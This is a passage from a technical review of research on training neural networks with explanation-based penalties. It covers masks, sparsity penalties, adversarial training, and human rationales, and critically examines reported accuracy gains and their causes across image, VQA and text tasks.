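Chance could produce a figure of that size. Suppose LIME's weights were noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. With the negative weights set to zero, the average is about $0.4s$, and 34% of the weights exceed it. In practice the digit's own superpixels should raise the average, so noise would exceed it less often. Still, a network could score around a third without using the patch. The comparison does not include a network trained on images without patches, which would have shown how LIME scores when the network has not learned to use a patch. Friedrich and colleagues also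 give no settings for LIME, so the size of the superpixels is unknown.

Test accuracy supports the same conclusion. The shades are random in the test images, and the network trained with the gradient penalty got 98.8% of them right, the same as the network that had never seen a patch. The shade may still shift its probabilities slightly, but seldom enough to change an answer. Five of the six methods brought LIME's score on Decoy MNIST down to between 32% and 38%, regardless of the kind of explanation they trained on. This looks more like a floor in the measurement than remaining reliance in five different networks. I think most of the 32% comes from coarse superpixels and noise, but only a direct test, such as changing the shade and measuring how far the output moves, could settle it.

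LIME's scores are more informative for comparing networks than as absolute values. On the fashion dataset, ranking the seven networks from lowest to highest LIME score gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least accurate. Only the bottom two swap places, and their accuracies differ by 0.1 points. The gradient score is less reliable. It ranks the network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty second, with a score of 2.1%, ahead of the one trained with counterexamples, which scored 8.1% but was nine points more accurate. No network was trained on LIME's output, which may be why LIME was a better check.

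There is no such agreement on ISIC19. The gradient penalty lowered the gradient score from 33.2% to 16.6%, and Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the methods work even where accuracy doesn't improve. Their two test sets give reason to doubt this. Both contain the same malignant photos, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the benign photos, which have patches in one set but not in the other. With ordinary training, the network is 4.6 points more accurate on the set with patches, which Friedrich and colleagues read as a sign that it still uses the patch to some extent. The gap is 6.1 points after the gradient penalty and 14.2 after the influence function penalty. Benign lesions with patches might be easier to recognise for some other reason, and the researchers found another likely confounder, the dark corners of some photos. But if the gap does measure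 reliance on the patch, the penalties improved the maps without removing that reliance.

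## Can a model be trained to have sparse attributions?

Unlike masks and counterexamples, a sparsity penalty does not require anyone to know which features a model should ignore. It pushes the model to rely on a few features, and training determines which ones.

An attribution method can produce sparse attributions even when the model relies on many features. LIME, for instance, lists at most six features if its limit is set to six, however many the model uses. Training for sparsity would instead change the model so that it relied on few features, and a list of six could then be complete.

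Researchers still work on shortening the list without changing the model. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) modifies integrated gradients to give more concise explanations of models that take patients' health records as input. A norm that measures how widely the scores are spread fell by 9 to 18%, and the results of two faithfulness tests barely changed.

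### An L1 penalty on input gradients

The 2017 gradient penalty squares the gradients of marked features. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO*, dropped the mask and replaced the squares with absolute values:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_d \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log \hat y_k \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. A sum of absolute values is called an L1 norm. Penalising it can push small entries to exactly zero, whereas penalising a sum of squares would only shrink them. Lasso penalises the L1 norm of a linear model's weights to the same effect.

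To measure sparsity, Ross and colleagues counted a feature as effective for an example if its gradient was at least a tenth as large as the largest one. The table gives the AUC or accuracy on held-out data, followed by the average number of effective features in brackets.

| Dataset | Input features | Ordinary training | L1 penalty on weights | L1 penalty on input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
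| Synthetic | 49 | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | 0.994 (2) |
| Adult Income | 89 | 0.905 (35) | 0.910 (15) | 0.910 (9) |
| Sepsis mortality | 47 | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | 0.827 (20) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,000 | 0.900 (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.3% (408) | – | 99.1% (166) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 80.9% (1,472) | – | 79.3% (1,432) |

The penalty did best on the synthetic data, where each label depends on the product of two features. It also helped predict deaths from sepsis, but there the ordinary network had badly overfitted. The network did worse than plain logistic regression (0.809), and an L1 penalty on its weights fixed most of the problem.

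On the newsgroup posts, the penalty cut the number of effective words from 4,167 to 35 but lowered the AUC by 0.08, so performance there was not comparable, although Ross and colleagues describe it as comparable across datasets. They conclude that sparsity is not a useful assumption for this dataset, perhaps because many words each carry a little evidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the gradients hardly became sparser.

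On the sepsis data, the penalty on weights reduced the sum of the network's absolute weights to 32, compared with 360 for the gradient penalty, but left a larger number of effective features. A network can have many large weights and still respond to only a few features at any one input. It can also respond to different features at different inputs, which a sparse linear model cannot do.

In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that the penalty also made networks less certain of their predictions. A model can lower an L1 penalty by shrinking all its input gradients, without ceasing to use any feature.

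### A penalty on the Gini index

This dependence on scale is one reason Erion and colleagues chose a different penalty. Suppose one model has importance scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) and another (⅛, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛). The L1 norm is 1 for the sparse model and ½ for the dense one, so an L1 penalty favours the dense one. The Gini index depends only on how the total is divided among the features, and is 0.75 for the sparse model and 0 for the dense one.

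Their penalty is

$$\Omega = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{d \sum_i \bar\phi_i} = -2G(\bar\phi)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average absolute expected gradients score of feature $i$ over the dataset. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by raising the Gini index. Because the scores are averages over all examples, this penalty asks for something stricter than the L1 gradient penalty. A model that used two features for each patient, but different ones for different patients, would have sparse individual explanations and a low Gini index overall.

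Erion and colleagues tested the Gini penalty on a health survey of 13,000 people, where the task was to predict who would still be alive after ten years. The survey has 35 features, which become 118 inputs once each category has its own column. They trained small networks on only 100 people, tuned them on another 100, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with new random samples. The Gini penalty gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than every alternative they tried, including L1 penalties on the weights and on the input gradients ($p < 10^{-4}$ for each comparison).

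Sparsity did not reduce accuracy here, which makes sense because there were more inputs (118) than training examples (100). Strengthening the penalty, though, smoothly traded validation accuracy for sparsity. The choice of attribution also mattered. Models trained with a Gini penalty on plain input gradients were sparser but did not predict better than models trained with the standard penalties on weights.

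Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, repeated this experiment with a cheaper way to get exact integrated gradients. They removed the constant terms, or biases, from every layer of a ReLU network. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies the output by $\alpha$, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. With zero as the reference there is nothing left to average, and

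$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The function $\min(1, x_1)$ from the worked example needs a constant, so a network without biases cannot compute it. Removing the biases from three networks lowered their top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet photo dataset by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

With the same Gini penalty, this attribution gave better predictions than any other method that needs only one gradient per example. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per example to match it, and did slightly better with more. One sample was enough in Erion's image experiments, but here it seems to lose some of the benefit. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 32 samples would take about 130 times as long as with their method.

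### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Adversarial training produces sparse attributions without any penalty on them. Researchers developed it to protect networks from tiny, deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong prediction. For each training example, the procedure looks for the change of at most $\varepsilon$ per feature that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed example.

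A linear model shows where the sparsity comes from. Let the model's score be $w \cdot x$, with a positive score meaning class +1 and a negative one class −1. The margin is the score times the true label $y$, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Take $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $x = (1, 0.5, 1)$ with true class +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst change lowers each feature that has a positive weight and raises the one that has a negative weight, giving (0.9, 0.6, 0.9). The new margin is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.65. It has dropped by 0.35, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. In general,

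$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y\, w \cdot (x + \delta) = y\, w \cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore contains an L1 penalty on the weights. The penalty is L1 because the change to each feature is limited separately. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the margin would drop by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Penalizing this quantity shrinks the weights but has no particular tendency to make individual ones zero.

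*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also proves that the average step of adversarial training shrinks the weights of features weaker than $\varepsilon$, the most the adversary can shift a feature. The proof assumes that features are independent within each class. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a feature averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. The adversary can turn those averages into −0.05 and +0.05, so the feature now points to the wrong class. A feature that averages ±0.4 still averages ±0.3 after the attack, so it remains useful.

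In such a model, integrated gradients give each feature a score proportional to its weight times its distance from the reference, so sparse weights mean sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to the largest L1 norm of the loss's integrated gradients between $x$ and any point within $\varepsilon$ of it. For a single-layer model with a standard convex loss, the total is exactly the adversarial loss. Completeness helps explain this. At the worst point, every feature has moved in the direction that raises the loss, so the scores all have the same sign and their absolute sum is the whole rise in the loss.

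A deep network is roughly linear near any one input, with the input gradient in place of $w$. A small attack lowers the margin by about $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient, so adversarial training should resemble the L1 gradient penalty. Because this is only an approximation, Chalasani and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training. They used convolutional networks for the two image datasets and logistic regression for the two tabular ones, Mushroom and Spambase. The table shows the change in the average Gini index of the integrated gradients and the drop in accuracy, both relative to ordinary training.

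| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy drop, adversarial training | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy drop, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Mushroom | 0.07 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Spambase | 0.12 | 0.9% | 0.10 | 0.3% |

For logistic regression, the L1 penalty on weights does nearly as well, as expected from the algebra. It has almost no effect on the image networks, because most weights in a deep network are not tied to a single pixel. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small, but 4.7% on Fashion-MNIST is a large loss for a gain of 0.06.

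### A theorem for two-layer networks

The linear argument does not prove anything about networks with hidden layers. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, take the next step with a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The training objective in the theorem has three parts:

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_\varepsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{weight decay}$$

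The middle part measures how easily an attack can move the output the wrong way. For a training example from class 0, it takes the largest rise in the output within $\varepsilon$ of the example and divides it by $\varepsilon$. For class 1, it uses the largest fall instead. It then averages these ratios over the training set. If the attack limits each feature separately, each ratio tends to the L1 norm of the input gradient as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

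The theorem lets the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. They have to shrink at the same rate, and slowly enough. One permitted choice is $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 for a million examples. The trained networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

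$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, \rho(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the data, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, and $[f]$ is the least weight decay with which an infinitely wide network could represent $f$. Put simply, the adversarial term breaks ties between equally good classifiers in favour of small L1 gradients, balanced against simplicity.

The result therefore matters only where there are ties. If the loss is the absolute error $|f - y|$, ties can occur in regions where both classes are equally likely, since every output between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss there. The theorem also covers cross-entropy, but that loss is strictly convex in the output, so under the theorem's assumptions there is only one best function, and the networks converge to it whatever its gradient is. Any sparsity that cross-entropy training produces must then come from the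 finite amount of data and the non-zero $\varepsilon$, which are absent in the limit.

Lunk and colleagues also note that their objective matches the usual form of adversarial training only for particular losses, although the two gave very similar results on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. They add that the theorem assumes training gets very close to the best possible value of the objective, and that the proof does not extend to deeper networks.

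Their measurements do use deeper networks. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 five times for each value of $\varepsilon$, and examined published ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Even a small $\varepsilon$, which hardly affected accuracy, lowered the average L1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of entries below a fixed threshold. It also raised the Hoyer sparsity, which compares the L1 norm with the Euclidean length. This result is more informative because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would cause the first two changes but leave the Hoyer sparsity the same. Hoyer sparsity did not rise with more weight decay, or with attacks limited by Euclidean length, which fits the explanation from the linear case.

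### Does sparser mean more faithful?

In the synthetic data in *The Neural LASSO*, the sparsest explanation left out features that the network needed. The L1 penalty left two effective features on average, which seems to fit a label that depends on the product of two features. But which two it depends on varies with the region, and the network has to work out the region from six other features, one of which is shifted by 10 in each example. A network with an AUC of 0.994 must be using these region features, yet with only two effective features on average, they can seldom have had sizeable gradients. This is presumably because a value so far from the others can change a little without changing the region.

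*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tests several properties of attributions after adversarial training, and also tries adding a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs intermediate feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes them with learned weights and adds the result to the originals. The results below are for input gradients. Instability measures how much an attribution changes relative to the change in the model's output. Faithfulness measures how fast accuracy falls in a removal test.

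| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
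| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity and faithfulness did not rise together. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the Gini index by 0.20, but faithfulness fell by 0.01. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet, smoothing raised faithfulness by 0.06 and barely changed the Gini index. Results were better for integrated gradients, whose faithfulness rose after adversarial training from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. All of these changes came with large drops in accuracy, including a drop of 25.5 points on ImageNette for a Gini gain of 0.02.

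Adversarial training also made the explanations less stable relative to the output on all three datasets. Smoothing undid more than half of this on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. (Against random noise in the input, adversarially trained networks did have the more stable maps.)

A removal test is hard to interpret when it is used to compare different networks. If one network relies on ten pixels and another on a hundred, deleting the top ten will hurt the first network's performance more, even if both attributions are perfectly accurate. The score therefore depends on how many pixels the network relies on as well as on how accurate the attribution is.

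Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale of 1 to 5, their trust in the model's classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary training, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The ordinarily trained network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others. The ratings measure plausibility, and the more plausible maps led the students to put more trust in the less accurate networks.

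An earlier method, from Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, aims directly at faithful gradients. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the input gradient and find the $k$ features with the smallest values.
2. Replace those features with random values.
3. Run the network on the altered input.
4. Add to the loss a measure of how far the new class probabilities differ from the original ones.

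This teaches the network to ignore features that it already relies on only slightly. The method needs no annotations, and it uses the gradient only to choose which features to replace, so training doesn't require second derivatives. It is still slower, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 75 seconds instead of 24. The method also cannot distinguish a confounder from a useful feature. If a network trained on Decoy MNIST relied mostly on the grey patch, the method could scramble parts of the digit and teach the network to ignore them.

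After this training, deleting the highest-scoring pixels on MNIST made accuracy fall faster for every gradient-based attribution that Ismail and colleagues tried. They ran this test only on MNIST because a black pixel there naturally represents missing information. The results for an ordinary network changed when they replaced pixels with the average value instead of black, or retrained the network after the deletions. They warn that removal tests may be unreliable on other data.

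Sparsity inside a network is even weaker evidence. Many text models contain an attention layer, which gives each word position a weight and passes on the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. These weights are usually all above zero, but a function called sparsemax can set many of them to exactly zero. The few words left look like an explanation. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they are one in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using recurrent networks and transformers on two sentiment datasets and 20 Newsgroups.

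They measured each input word's importance using gradients and by deleting the word, then calculated how evenly importance was spread over the words. Importance stayed widely spread no matter how sparse the attention was, because the vector at each position also carries information from the surrounding words. An attention layer could put all its weight on the fifth position, for example, while the vector there summarised the entire sentence.

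On a set of film reviews, attention weights agreed less with the words' importance as the attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues also claim that sparser attention spread importance more widely, but they report negative correlations between the sparsity setting and the spread. Since higher settings make attention sparser, those correlations would mean the opposite. If the signs are right, sparse attention did concentrate importance somewhat, though not enough to single out a small set of words that the prediction depended on.

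## Does training on explanations improve models, and are the explanations the cause?

On Decoy MNIST, higher test accuracy is good evidence that a network relies less on the grey patch. On most real datasets, a gain from training on human masks is harder to interpret. Retraining the model with meaningless masks is the simplest way to find out whether the human masks caused the gain.

### Random cues in visual question answering

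Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a photo and a question about it and chooses an answer. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can do well by answering "tennis" whatever the photo shows. The VQA-CP dataset exposes such guessing because its test questions have a different mix of answers from its training questions.

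Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, apparently by making networks respond to the right parts of the photo. Both represent each region of the photo as a vector and score the region for an answer by summing the input gradient of that answer's probability over the vector's entries. HINT penalises the network when these scores rank the regions differently from how people rank them. SCR only divides regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the network when a non-influential region scores higher for the right answer than an influential one, or when the region that scores highest for the right answer scores even higher for a wrong answer.

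Shrestha and colleagues kept both methods but replaced the human cues. In one version, they changed each importance score $h$ to $1 - h$, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. Two others used random scores, one fixed and one redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five runs. In VQAv2, the mix of answers is the same in the training and test data.

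| Training | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQAv2, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, reversed cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
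| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| No cues, all answers pushed towards zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CP test data, replacing the human cues with meaningless ones changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Networks trained on the two kinds of cues were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

All these networks fitted the training data worse than the ordinary one. Shrestha and colleagues think this is why the networks improved on VQA-CP, where the answer frequencies learned in training are misleading. On VQAv2, where those frequencies still hold, every version lost accuracy. To test the idea, they dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. The penalty did about as well as the human cues when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data (last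 row of the table).

It also worked on the whole training set, with a test accuracy of 48.2%, which is odd. Suppose an answer is right in a share $t$ of the cases that look alike to the network. With the penalty at the strength they used, the loss for a score $p$ is

$$-t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p) - \log(1-p)$$

and its minimum is at $p = t/2$. A network that minimised this loss fully would halve all its scores and still choose the same answers. So the gain presumably comes from the way the penalty disturbs training, since the scores it aims at would change nothing.

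The human cues had some effect. HINT lost less accuracy on VQAv2 with them than with the other cues, and the highest-scoring region was more often relevant. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, that region was not among the three most relevant. VQA-CP is also an unusual test, because a network can improve on it by learning the training data less well. The result shows that gains on VQA-CP are poor evidence for the value of human cues, but it doesn't rule out that better methods could use them.

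### What else could cause a gain?

If the masks help because they mark the correct features, masks that mark the same number of wrong features should not help. Random or shuffled masks test this, and reversed masks are a stronger test.

The penalty might instead make the model smoother. Quintin Pope, in his AI safety series *Alignment Papers Roundup*, guesses that random cues work by shrinking the model's input gradients. This is plausible for HINT, since a network can hardly match a ranking that changes on every pass and does better by making all its gradients small. To test this, one can compare the masked penalty with one that penalizes the gradients of all features equally and is tuned as carefully. The zero-answer penalty does not settle the question. It contains no input gradients, but it may still shrink them, because scores near zero lie on the flat part of the sigmoid.

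Marking the important words in a review also takes time that the annotator could have spent labelling another review. Random masks can't test whether that time was better spent on explanations, because they take no annotation time. The comparison has to be with a model trained on labels that took the same total annotation time.

### A method that beat its random control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, answered Shrestha and colleagues with a method that uses the masks in several ways at once. Take the question "What colour is the cube?" and a photo in which a mask marks the cube. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

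- **Sufficiency:** hide every region except the cube, and train the network to give the right answer.
- **Uncertainty:** hide the cube, and train the network to give every answer the same probability.
- **Invariance:** penalise the attributions of all the other regions, much as the 2017 gradient penalty does.
- **Alignment:** make the whole attribution proportional to the human importance scores.

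"Hiding" a region means replacing its vector with a vector of all −1s. Ying and colleagues tried computing the attributions with expected gradients and with several methods that remove regions, including a differentiable version of SHAP. To their surprise, the plain input gradient worked best at comparable amounts of computation.

They tested mainly on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for every question. To create shifted data, they grouped the questions by their first few words and split each group 80/20 between the familiar and shifted data, so that question types common in one were rare in the other. In the table, plausibility is the rank correlation between the attribution and the human scores, times 100. The "random subsets" method uses no annotations; it hides randomly chosen regions and trains the model to give the right answer.

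| Training | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Accuracy with only the marked regions | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 28.8 |
| Random subsets | 71.7 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 | 76.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 61.2 | 37.2 |
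| All four (VisFIS) | 72.8 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 22.7 |
| All four, random masks | 69.7 | 33.3 | – | – |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when it used random masks, so the content of the masks clearly mattered. But random masks are harmful here, because the uncertainty objective then trains the network to be unsure even when the cube is in view. Random subsets are a fairer comparison, and VisFIS still scored 4.7 points higher than they did on shifted data. About a third of its gain over ordinary training (2.3 of 7.0 points) was achievable without annotations.

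VisFIS also improved accuracy on the shifted parts of two datasets of real photos, by 3.1 points on GQA and 2.5 on VQA-HAT. VQA-HAT is the closest to ordinary human annotation, since people made its masks by uncovering parts of a blurred image with a mouse. On all three datasets, the HINT and SCR losses and a plain gradient penalty did no better than training without annotations. That fits the suspicion that their earlier gains depended on VQA-CP.

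### Are the explanations the reason?

Ying and colleagues then asked why VisFIS helps. Their results fit poorly with the usual account, which is that the network's attributions become more plausible and its reasoning improves with them. The most accurate network in the table has less plausible attributions than the ordinary one (22.7 against 28.8), and across all their CLEVR-XAI networks the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility was only 0.14.

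Across about 4 million individual predictions, the relation between plausibility and accuracy depended on how faithful the attributions were. Faithfulness was measured by the change in the network's confidence when the regions with the highest attributions were kept or deleted. Among the most faithful attributions, the network was right about 12.5% of the time when the attributions were least plausible and about 90% of the time when they were most plausible. Among unfaithful attributions, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

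Ying and colleagues think this suggests that supervision works by making faithful explanations more plausible, but they concede that the trends are not necessarily causal. A model could give both a right answer and a plausible explanation because the question is easy, without either causing the other. A causal test would have to change plausibility while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Alignment alone comes closest to this, and it raised both plausibility and accuracy.

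Ying and colleagues also checked whether "right reason" scores can replace a test on shifted data. The scores were accuracy with only the marked regions, uncertainty without them, and stability when the unmarked regions change. On their own, these had correlations of 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16 with accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86, and adding all three scores to it gave 0.85. The network in the table's uncertainty row answered only 10.8% of questions correctly from the marked regions, yet it beat the ordinary network on shifted data. Ying and colleagues still consider the scores reasonable goals for a model, but they do not recommend them as measures of how it will generalise.

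### Text classifiers on unfamiliar data

In text, the human masks are usually called rationales, meaning the words that justify a label. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to judge whether short film reviews from the SST dataset are positive, and penalised differences between the model's attributions and the rationales. Accuracy hardly changed on SST but rose by up to 6 points on reviews from other sources.

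These averages come from three training runs. The ordinary model's accuracy on Movies, an outside dataset of long film reviews, had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so one or two bad runs could create a gap of that size. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated the comparison with 15 runs, using the same kind of model and measure of disagreement. The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points. One pair of columns is for a penalty on gradient × input, which multiplies each input gradient by the input's value, and the other is for a penalty on the last layer's attention weights.

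| Test data | Gradient × input, Joshi and colleagues | Gradient × input, Ferreira and colleagues | Attention, Joshi and colleagues | Attention, Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (familiar) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Yelp | +2.5 | +0.3 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Amazon | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Movies | +5.7 | +0.1 | +6.3 | +2.1 |

(Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and Ferreira and colleagues F1, and their Amazon reviews come from different collections.)

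With more runs, the gain from gradient × input nearly vanishes and the gain from attention shrinks. The remaining gain comes largely from improvements in the worst runs. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one benefit of the penalty is that fewer runs produce models that generalise badly. However, a penalty could provide this benefit without teaching the model which words matter.

They also examined the trained models with attribution methods not used in training. They measured plausibility as an AUC, the chance that a word in the rationale scores higher than a word outside it. On SST, the attention penalty raised the plausibility of attention from 35.6% to 78.6%, but it changed little beyond the last layer's attention. Plausibility went from 50.7% to 50.6% for gradient × input and from 58.5% to 58.4% for DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers.

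Ferreira and colleagues then put a hard limit on the disagreement with the rationales and applied it to attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers. This time the plausibility of the other attributions rose too, to 67.6% for gradient × input and 76.9% for DecompX, so the model probably did rely more on the marked words. But F1 fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on SST, from 94.4% to 92.4% on Yelp and from 91.0% to 89.6% on Movies. If reliance on the marked words had caused the earlier gains, more of it should have helped on unfamiliar reviews. However, the strict limit may have lowered F1 by making the model harder to train in other ways.

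Their test covers only sentiment. Joshi and colleagues reported a larger gain in judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. F1 on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 46.2% to as much as 55.3%, depending on how they measured disagreement, again over three runs.

Some of their other results don't fit well with the idea that detailed human marks cause the gains. Automatically applied lists of positive and negative words did about as well on the outside reviews as rationales written for individual reviews. With gradient × input, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% when a random 5% of the reviews had rationales, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If better information about the important words caused the gains, accuracy should rise more steadily as more reviews have rationales.

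Joshi and colleagues controlled for annotation effort. On average, crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a review and 110 seconds to mark the words that supported a known label. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour of marking words, enough for 16 reviews, helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling new reviews, enough for 615. Small batches of new labels lowered accuracy at first, perhaps because the new workers judged reviews differently from the original workers, and this may partly explain the result.

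When annotators had more time, labelling caught up with marking rationales. One test uses film reviews that people edited to change their meaning, and counts a review as correct only if the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. That share rose from 71.8% before any extra annotation to 77.1% after 48 hours of labelling, 73.4% after 48 hours of marking rationales and 78.7% after 48 hours of doing both. The evidence for rationales over labels is therefore strongest when annotators have little time, and it comes from small samples.

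### Rationales in 2025

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) ran a broader but shallower test. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six text datasets, penalizing the difference between the last layer's attention and the rationales.

Averaged over three runs, the penalty raised F1 in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56 model-task combinations, is about what chance would produce if the penalty had no effect. In the bootstrap test, the improvement was consistent in 83%, 43%, 25% and 0% of those cases respectively, or ten combinations in all, five of them for BERT.

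The most promising result also came from BERT, on the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. The penalty raised BERT's F1 by 1% on topics that appeared in training and by 14% on new topics. None of the other models gained consistently on new topics. BERT's result resembles the older pattern of larger gains on unfamiliar data, but Kamp and colleagues compared the penalty with ordinary training, not with random rationales, so the gain could have come from general regularisation.

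Kamp and colleagues had hoped to predict when training on rationales helps. They tested sufficiency, measured here as the drop in the probability of the right label when the model is given only the marked words. A small drop should mean that the rationale is informative and worth training on. Across the datasets, they found no significant relation between sufficiency and the benefit of training. For now, someone with a new task has to try the penalty to find out whether it helps.

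### Boxes around objects

One result from work on images is hard to explain by general regularisation. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues trained image classifiers with bounding boxes, which take much less effort to draw than exact outlines. Their "energy" loss raises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. The loss doesn't depend on where in the box the attribution falls, so the network can still ignore the background in the corners. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly changed the results.

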